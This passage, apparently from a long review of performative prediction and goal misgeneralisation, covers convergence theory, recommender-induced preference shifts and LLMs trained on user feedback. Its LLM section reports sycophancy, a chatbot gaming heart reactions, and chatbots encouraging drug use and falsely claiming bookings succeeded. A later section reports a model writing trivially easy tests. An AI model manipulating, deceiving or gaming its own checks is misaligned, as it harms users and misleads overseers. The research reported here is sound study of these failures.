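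$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.333$.

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for salaried borrowers | Their actual repayment rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, even though only the stable model's forecasts come true. The optimal model's exaggerated forecasts push borrowers' chances of repaying further apart, which makes repayment easier to predict.

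Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing loss steering, as opposed to learning. If the bank switched from the stable model to the optimal one and borrowers did not react, its loss would rise from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because the new forecasts fit the old borrowers worse. The borrowers' reaction then lowers the loss to 0.1833. Repeated risk minimisation does not optimise for this gain, because it takes the latest data as given, but other training methods can reward a system for changing its inputs.

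Raising a forecast can also lower the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a travel-time forecast that drivers use to choose their route. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain would add 12, and each forecast minute above 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. If the app forecasts 42 minutes on a rainy day, the trip takes 36. Repeated retraining then gives forecasts of 36, 39 and 37.5 minutes, which alternate below and above the stable value of 38 as they approach it. In this example the stable forecast is also optimal, because it is exactly right and no forecast can have a lower loss.

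### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining always converges. It uses three constants.

The first, $\varepsilon$, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

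The left side is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of soil, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times how far it moves. The coin's $\varepsilon$ is this constant.

The second constant, $\gamma$, describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. A loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as a bowl with curvature $\gamma$, so it has a single lowest point and no flat stretches near it. The third, $\beta$, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when either the data or the parameters change. Under these conditions,

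$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the factor on the right is below 1, and retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that a company changes its deployed model by a distance $\Delta$. The data then move by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. At the old best fit the slope was zero, so it is now at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. In a bowl with curvature at least $\gamma$, a point where the slope is $s$ lies no further than $s/\gamma$ from the bottom. The new best fit is therefore within $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\Delta$ of the old one. Each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the round before, and the models close in on one point. (If the parameters have limits,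 the best fit may lie at an edge where the slope isn't zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same bound.)

In the coin example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 2, so the factor is 0.2, which matches the rate at which the gap shrank above. At that rate, three rounds reduce a gap to less than a hundredth of its size. With a factor of 0.99, the same reduction could take about 460 rounds, so a guarantee of convergence may have little practical use when the feedback is almost strong enough to void it.

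The theorem also limits how far apart the two kinds of good model can be. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most $L_z$, every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

So when feedback is weak, a company that simply retrains ends up near the best available model. The bound can be loose. For the coin, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, it allows a gap of 0.4, but the actual gap is 0.083.

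### When retraining goes round in circles

Without a limit on how abruptly people respond to forecasts, there may be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a single forecast $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. That produces an outcome of 0, so retraining changes the forecast back to 0. The forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is always as wrong as possible. The best forecast is one half, which is always wrong by one half, but retraining on the latest data never reaches it.

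Abrupt responses like this one are common, though the example looks artificial. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Data from Wisconsin's public schools show a jump in actual graduation rates at that cutoff. Doctors who treat every patient above a certain risk score would produce a similar jump. Whenever people turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, a tiny change in the model can move someone across the cutoff and change what happens to them, so the smooth response that the theorem needs may not exist.

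Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition on the loss also matters, because if the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, retraining can jump between two extremes however weak the feedback is. A sloping line is lowest at one end, and even a tiny change in its tilt can move the best fit to the other. Developers can add curvature by penalising large parameters, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a penalty large enough to guarantee convergence may eliminate the meaningful solutions. For the bank, a very heavy penalty would force $\theta$ towards zero, and retraining would converge on a model that gives every applicant nearly the same forecast.

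### Applicants who adapt to the model

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework that specifies how people respond to a decision rule. The institution publishes a classifier, and each person then chooses new features $x'$ to maximise the benefit from the classifier's decision minus the cost of changing. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the institution) moves first and the others respond. If the institution foresees the response and chooses the classifier with the lowest resulting loss, that classifier is the performatively optimal model.

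Perdomo and colleagues simulated such a game with public credit-scoring records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Applicants could manipulate three of the ten features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. They wanted a low predicted risk, but incurred a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon}\|x' - x\|^2$ for changing their features from $x$ to $x'$. Their best response was to move each of the three features by $\varepsilon$ times the weight the bank gave it, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk.

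Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of $\varepsilon$, but for large values the bank's model kept swinging back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a version in which the bank made one small adjustment per round instead of refitting the model completely. This version also converged for small $\varepsilon$, even though none of the values they tried met the theorem's condition for that method. The conditions are therefore sufficient for convergence but not always necessary.

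The simulation combined data from real people with simulated reactions, and it assumed that changing features had no effect on whether someone defaulted. A real borrower who pays off a credit card to improve a score may also become less likely to default, in which case the bank's model has improved the outcome.

In the cost formula, a larger $\varepsilon$ means that changing one's features is easier, so the writing tool on Freelancer.com in effect raised $\varepsilon$. By the same logic, AI could keep retraining from settling in a market where it used to settle, even if the institutions there kept the same training method and applicants wanted the same things as before.

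### Outside changes and slow reactions

An economy also changes for reasons unrelated to any model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this by mixing the two sources. In round $t$, the data come from

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1 - a_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + a_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is a distribution that the model can't affect and $a_t$ is its share of the data. There may no longer be one stable model to reach, because the stable point can move from round to round. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure how much extra loss retraining accumulates compared with a company that always had the current stable model. Under conditions like those of the original theorem, this total is at most a constant times the distance from the first model to its stable point plus the total distance that the stable point travels.

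The outside component, $P_t$, dilutes the feedback. If half the data always come from outside, retraining can tolerate feedback twice as strong. But if $P_t$ changes quickly, the company is always fitting its model to conditions that have just passed.

A company can't determine which source is responsible for a change using ordinary monitoring tools. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose an experiment in which the company replaces its model's predictions for some incoming cases with an arbitrary pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. If a type of case becomes more or less common depending on the prediction it received, the predictions are probably the cause. In tests on artificial data, the method reliably detected strong feedback and gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without feedback. It performed worse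 when the feedback was weak and the intervals were short. The experiment also gives some people arbitrary predictions, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but is hard to defend for loans.

The original framework also assumes that people respond fully and at once. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj let the past persist. Each round's distribution is a mixture of the previous one and the one that the current model would eventually produce:

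$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{D}_{t-1} + \lambda\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t).$$

A music service is a natural example, because listeners' tastes depend on years of recommendations and not just on this week's playlist.

We can add this kind of memory to the coin. Suppose only a tenth of the response arrives in each round ($\lambda = 0.1$), and the bank has just deployed the model that ignores feedback, with $\theta = 0.20$. The next model has $\theta = 0.204$, compared with 0.24 for the original coin. The stable value is still 0.25, but the remaining gap now shrinks by only 8% a round, so it takes about 20 rounds to make the progress that the original coin made in one. A bank that studied only the first round would see less than a tenth of the eventual change and might conclude that its model had almost no effect.

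### Many learners in one market

A collective shift, like that of the five hundred banks, needs a distribution map that depends on every bank's model. In this setting Farina and Perdomo report an earlier convergence condition by Narang and co-workers. For each learner $i$ we compute the same ratio as before, $\varepsilon_i\beta_i/\gamma_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ measures how strongly that learner's data respond to everyone's models taken together. Retraining converges if

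$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2} < 1.$$

A single learner with a ratio of 0.2 easily satisfies the condition. With 25 such learners, the left side equals 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

A single firm can easily miss a shift that many firms cause together. Suppose that a borrower's chance of repaying depends on the average forecast of all five hundred banks, with the same total feedback strength of 0.2. If all the banks retrain, their forecasts move through 0.20, 0.24 and 0.248, just as the single bank's did. But a bank that experimented by changing only its own model would measure a feedback strength of $0.2/500$, or 0.0004. Each bank could reasonably report that its predictions don't affect borrowers, even though the banks together had changed the market.

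Steering also becomes harder. A single bank would choose $\theta = 0.333$ to minimize its loss. Each of five hundred banks acting for itself would choose about 0.2501, almost the same as the stable model, because it would get little of the benefit from exaggerating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions, and suggest that it could inform antitrust investigations. One of five hundred banks would have very little of this power, but if all five hundred bought their forecasts from one supplier, that supplier might have a great deal. Even when each firm has little performative power, the firms' predictions together may still change the market substantially.

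Several learners can also make a market unpredictable. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners who all try to predict the same outcome. In some settings, learners who update cautiously reach a stable and optimal state, but updating too aggressively can make their models unstable and even chaotic in the mathematical sense, where tiny differences in the starting point lead to completely different paths. The paper proves that chaos is possible but does not establish how often real markets come close to it.

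All these models concern predictors, but many AI systems take actions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards its actions bring. Perdomo and colleagues point out that this is already a case of performative prediction, since the policy affects which situations the system encounters. In the usual version, the rules of the environment stay fixed, as they did for the agent that cleared its world of monsters. Performative reinforcement learning covers the harder case in which the rules also change in response to the policy, as they would for a trading agent whose rivals change their strategies after seeing how it trades.

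### Randomising over models

When feedback is too strong for the convergence theorem, even methods more sophisticated than retraining are unlikely to find a stable model efficiently in general. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that just above the theorem's threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model's parameters. A stable model still exists in these cases, but a company might have no practical way to find it.

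Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by changing what counts as a solution. Instead of one model, the company keeps a collection and draws one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo proved that any "no-regret" algorithm produces such a mixture. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss over many rounds ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Many standard methods qualify, including common forms of gradient descent, the usual way of training a model by small steps.

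Their theorem needs no assumption about how people respond, because no-regret algorithms have a guarantee that holds even against an opponent who sees each model and then picks the worst possible data for it. A population that reacts to the model, however abruptly, can't produce worse data than that opponent.

Suppose the company whose forecast alternated between 1 and 0 retrains on all past outcomes instead of just the latest. After the initial 0, its forecasts are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. Its average squared error falls towards a quarter, compared with 1 when it used only the latest data. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several learners and to worlds with memory, again without limits on the strength of the feedback. The individual models may still behave chaotically and never settle, because the guarantee covers only the average loss over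 the whole history.

The method originally required many deployments, which can be impractical. A social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduced the number to roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ is the error allowed. Making the error ten times smaller then adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. The result is more useful for a credit score with twenty inputs than for a language model with billions of parameters, partly because the language model's $d$ is so large and partly because the result assumes a convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have.

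### Stable models in bad worlds

A stable model can still perform badly, because stability means only that the available data give no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Suppose a bank's forecasts always come true, so that if it predicts a 30% chance of default for a group, 30% of the group defaults. Every forecast is then stable, and a forecast of 50% has the highest possible performative risk even though it is perfectly accurate as a probability. Perdomo proves a much more general version of this result, in which a predictor passes very demanding tests of accuracy and still has the highest performative risk.

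Choosing the optimal model wouldn't solve the bank's problem either. A forecast that 0% of borrowers will default and a forecast that 100% will default both come true, so both have a loss of zero. The theory treats these outcomes as equally good because it takes the loss function as given. The coin example has a milder form of the same problem. Under the stable model, 25% of borrowers without a salary repay, compared with 23.3% under the optimal one. If the bank cares about those borrowers, squared error is the wrong loss, which the theorems can't show.

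The company's data may also mislead it about people outside its records. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and the wider population of possible users. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, since the more a model affects the people it learns from, the less it can learn from their behaviour about anyone else.

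The original theory also assumes that the distribution map never changes over time. Newer results relax this assumption, but in their most general form they guarantee only that no fixed model would have done better on average over the whole period. If conditions change enough, every fixed model may perform poorly, so matching the best of them may still mean performing poorly.

The theory also does not address what goal a system has learned. Goal misgeneralisation requires at least two solutions that fit the training data about equally well. The convergence theorem rules this out by assuming a strongly convex loss, which has only one lowest point, so any model with nearly the lowest loss must have nearly the same parameters. The later results on mixtures allow ties, but they compare models only by their loss on the data that the deployed models produce. Two lending agents that approve the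 same applicants today would have the same loss and count as equally stable, even if one had learned to lend to good borrowers and the other to salaried applicants.

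## When a system scores better by changing its own inputs

Some training methods reward a system for changing its inputs, and their designers don't always notice. The bank in the coin example had no reason to steer its borrowers because it used plain retraining.

Many self-induced shifts are only by-products. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in some category, such as cookery videos. It rarely shows them, so the user has few chances to click on one, and the recommender never gets the data that would correct its mistake. It gains nothing from this and probably loses some clicks.

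A change that is only a by-product of a system's use can still do serious harm. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the model and treated them less aggressively, they would get sicker and the model's predictions would become wrong.

In other cases the shift raises the system's score. Suppose half of a news site's readers always click on sport, while the other half choose between sport and politics at random. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can be right at most 75% of the time. If it drives the second half away, it can be right every time without learning anything new about its readers.

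A shift that raises a system's score may still be welcome. If the collision alarm's designers score it on the number of crashes, for example, it scores better by preventing them. If they scored it on the accuracy of its predictions instead, every crash it prevented would count as an error.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

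For example, a model could get a perfect score on its test data by memorising the answers, so there is an incentive to memorise them. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. Similarly, the news recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, but a myopic algorithm, which learns only from the current click, gets no information about who comes back tomorrow. Even if a change in the training method revealed the incentive, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

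Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour. A myopic recommender may still drive readers away by accident.

When a learner doesn't exploit an incentive, an outside observer can't easily tell whether the incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner is too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

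### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers in each round. Both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round is exactly zero instead of random.

Suppose the first number normally has variance $\sigma^2$ and the second has variance 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + 1$. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its expected error from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the $\sigma^2$ from the following round. Over many rounds, this lowers the average error if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the total error falls from 2 to about 1.25 per round.

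Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find the trick, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round. For a second prediction of $\hat{y}_2$, the expected error has slope $2\hat{y}_2$, which always pushes the prediction back towards zero. The benefit comes a round later, in the error on the other number, and no gradient connects that error to the earlier prediction. The learners that Krueger and colleagues trained this way passed the test.

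They then added population-based training, a common method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals it ranks them by their latest score, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. Each copy keeps both the original's settings and what it has learned.

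The researchers left the loss function unchanged, but learners in large populations now often failed the test. Training is noisy, so a learner's second prediction may stray above 0.5. That learner then has an easier first number to predict and tends to rank higher, so the method copies it. Gradient descent still pushes the second prediction back towards zero, but the copying can outweigh that push.

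### Playing against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if they cooperated. Here an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it 0.5 more now and loses it 1 in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agents were trained to maximise only the current reward, so an agent passes the test by defecting. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to cooperate now in order to change its later inputs.

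Agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm passed the test. With population-based training, agents often failed by cooperating, especially in large populations with frequent copying. Some cooperated even when the method ranked them after every round on that round's reward alone, so ranking agents over more rounds than they themselves considered does not fully explain the cooperation.

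This happens because the two processes make different comparisons. The agent's own algorithm compares two actions in the same situation, where defecting scores higher. The ranking compares whole agents, each in a situation that its past moves created. A steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector earns −0.5, so the cooperator ranks higher.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all start by cooperating. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the method copies it over one of the others. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5. If we follow the example further, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0. The method then starts overwriting the defectors, and a few rounds later all five agents cooperate again.

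The researchers also found a failure without a population, in Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action. If an agent had cooperated and defected equally often in the past, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly earns 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before, and −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the time before. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, although the algorithm gave no weight to future rewards.

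The researchers got that result only by starting each agent in the cooperative state and giving it an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting. Without these, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the tests show that an algorithm set to ignore the future can behave as if it takes the future into account. They do not show how often this happens in larger systems.

### Why swapping environments worked only in the tests

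Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment after every round. If a learner gives up some reward to make the next round easier, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place, which may then rank above the one that gave up the reward.

This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten agents with copying after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning agents settled into cooperating.

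The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts which article they will click on and puts it at the top. When a reader sees a topic, readers of the same type become slightly more interested in it, and readers who like what they see visit more often. These rules produce some shift under any algorithm, so the researchers tested whether population-based training would increase it.

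With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and further. Faster learning alone might explain the extra shift, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more shift than the ordinary ones, but below it they caused less. Only fairly strong learners seem to have exploited the incentive. The pattern also depended on the researchers' choice to let the mix of readers change faster than their interests.

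Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies differ only in the last move, and the best action for the current round is always the same. The news sites start with identical readers, but their audiences diverge until one site may have mostly sports fans and another mostly politics readers. A recommender that moves between sites has to keep learning a new audience.

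The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another. Five hundred lending agents would still affect one another even if they swapped banks, because all the banks depend on the same economy.

### Recommenders that change people's tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a myopic recommender with one trained to maximise engagement over a longer period. They simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see. They also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

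They judged the results in three ways. The first was engagement, meaning how well the chosen items suited users' tastes at the time. The second measured how well the same items would have suited the tastes users started with, and the third measured how well they would have suited the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
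|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but largely from items its users would not have valued at the start. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, which shows that hiding an incentive does not prevent the shift.

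In the last two rows, the researchers added the second and third measures to the training objective, so it is no surprise that those scores improved. The more useful result is that the long-term recommender lost about 30% of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive, so the simulation shows what can happen when the incentive is strong enough.

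Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on which party people supported.

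Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is turned off. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change its users in ways that outlast it. It doesn't show that X's algorithm scored better by changing their opinions. The algorithm may have promoted posts that people already found engaging and shifted their views as a by-product. To find out, researchers would need to compare X's algorithm with a similar one whose training ignored users' later behaviour.

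### Language models trained on their users' reactions

Companies also train chatbots on feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it did well in formal evaluations and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, though the update included several other changes.

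In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta partly on a prediction of whether users would respond to a message with a heart emoji. They then randomly assigned real users to different versions. With a low weight on the prediction, heart reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a higher weight, heart reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts were rare, so even the larger gain was only from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages.

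Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the higher weight. That version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The chatbot was exploiting a proxy, but Han and colleagues did not measure any change in the users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a safety-tuned language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, who were played by another model. In one setting, the chatbot gave therapy-style advice, and some users rated it highly if it encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their description and encourage their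 habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language largely failed to detect the problem, and the attempted remedies were unreliable. In a booking task where the user couldn't see that the booking had failed, the chatbot learned to claim it had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

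Most of this behavior exploits users as they already are. In the therapy setting, each conversation had only one reply, so the chatbot found susceptible people but did not make anyone susceptible. A setting about risky decisions is closer to self-induced shift. The chatbot encouraged simulated users to try something harmful, which they enjoyed at first, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also found that training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show clearly more harm than training over one or two, so their results don't show whether a chatbot would learn to change people gradually over months.

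### Hiding the incentive or limiting the shift

A more recent method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is meant to keep long-run incentives hidden without giving up useful planning. It trains an agent only on the reward for its current action, but includes in that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can then learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

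The paper proves that when such an agent chooses an action, its training gives it an incentive to influence the current state and reward, but not later ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning also creates incentives to influence later states and rewards. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, which made its next task easier. The new method avoided this and produced better code, although its measured reward was lower.

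The protection does not stop an agent from flattering the overseer in a single step, and the multi-step problem can return if the overseer's judgement depends on what happened after the action. The population-based experiments suggest another weakness. If a company trained ten myopic chatbots and kept the one that retained the most users after six months, it would be doing by hand what population-based training does automatically, and could select one that made its users dependent.

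Developers could instead limit the shift directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, then capping both the change at any one step and the total change over a period. A cap also covers changes that are by-products of the system's behavior, which hiding an incentive does not. The baseline is hard to choose because people's preferences change anyway, and ought to change when they hear a good argument. Krueger and colleagues therefore prefer managing incentives, since a system with no incentive to change people's preferences need not have an incentive to preserve them.

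### A fault in the specification

Krueger and colleagues call this a specification problem. The news site's designers wanted accurate predictions of their readers' interests, but the score rewarded accuracy however the recommender achieved it. The choice of learning algorithm helps determine how a system achieves a high score, so adding population-based training could change the system's behaviour even though the way it was scored stayed the same.

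On this view, a system that changes its inputs to raise its score is not a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the feedback rewarded the behaviour the designers did not want. Self-induced shift can therefore cause problems even when a system has learned exactly the goal its training rewarded, though researchers disagree about how to classify some cases.

Shifts that are by-products are more relevant to goal misgeneralisation. The lending agents earned no reward for making a salary a less reliable sign of a good borrower, but that change would still reveal any agent that had learned to favour salaried applicants.

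## How a goal learned before the change goes wrong after it

The lending agent that favours salaried applicants is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real agents with the same kind of fault in simple video games. In two of these games, the agent's own actions caused the change that exposed the fault.

### Two sets of parameters with the same score

Shah and colleagues start from an ordinary description of machine learning, in which training searches a family of functions $f_\theta$ for one with a high score $s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ on the training data. Sometimes two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well on those data but behave differently on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$, the situations the system meets in use. The score can't separate them, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the parameters' random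 starting values.

The paper's simplest example needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a woman called Alice by finding three weights, for price, stops and night travel, that reproduce her past choices. It multiplies each feature of a flight by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The weights 1, −5 and 2 would describe someone who also dislikes stops but enjoys paying more and flying at night. Here are the totals for the two choices in the training data, where a night flight counts as 1:

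| Choice | Price | Stops | Night | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | 1 | **−10** | **9** |
| First | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| First | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 1 | **−11** | **10** |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights result in choosing the non-stop night flight each time, so an assistant with the wrong weights gets a perfect training score. If all the flights next week are non-stop, it will tend to book expensive night flights where Alice would have taken cheap daytime ones.

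This example also shows the difference between being capable of a task and behaving consistently with a goal. If resetting three weights counts as a little tuning, the assistant is capable of choosing as Alice would. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no weight for that feature. In training, its behaviour is consistent with both the right and the wrong set of weights. Afterwards, its behaviour is consistent only with the wrong set, although it is still capable of using the right one, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralisation.

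### CoinRun and the moved coin

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues caused the shift themselves by moving the coin away from the right-hand end of the level. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, the agent got almost as much reward as with a visible one, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident while moving right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

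The agent in this experiment had two parts, a policy that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the policy had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped at the wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got that far, so the two parts had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

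It is less clear that CoinRun meets the capability condition. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a controller that could hand any move over to an expert. When given the screen as input, the controller handed over 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When given only the agent's internal representation of the screen, it handed over less often with the coin present (6.1%) than with it absent (13.4%), and mostly did so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin.

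If they are right, the agent would have to learn to detect coins before it could pursue them. It would still know how to jump and dodge, so this might take much less training than starting from scratch, but the experiment didn't measure the difference. The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation may therefore be partly a capability failure by the stricter definition.

### Monster Gridworld

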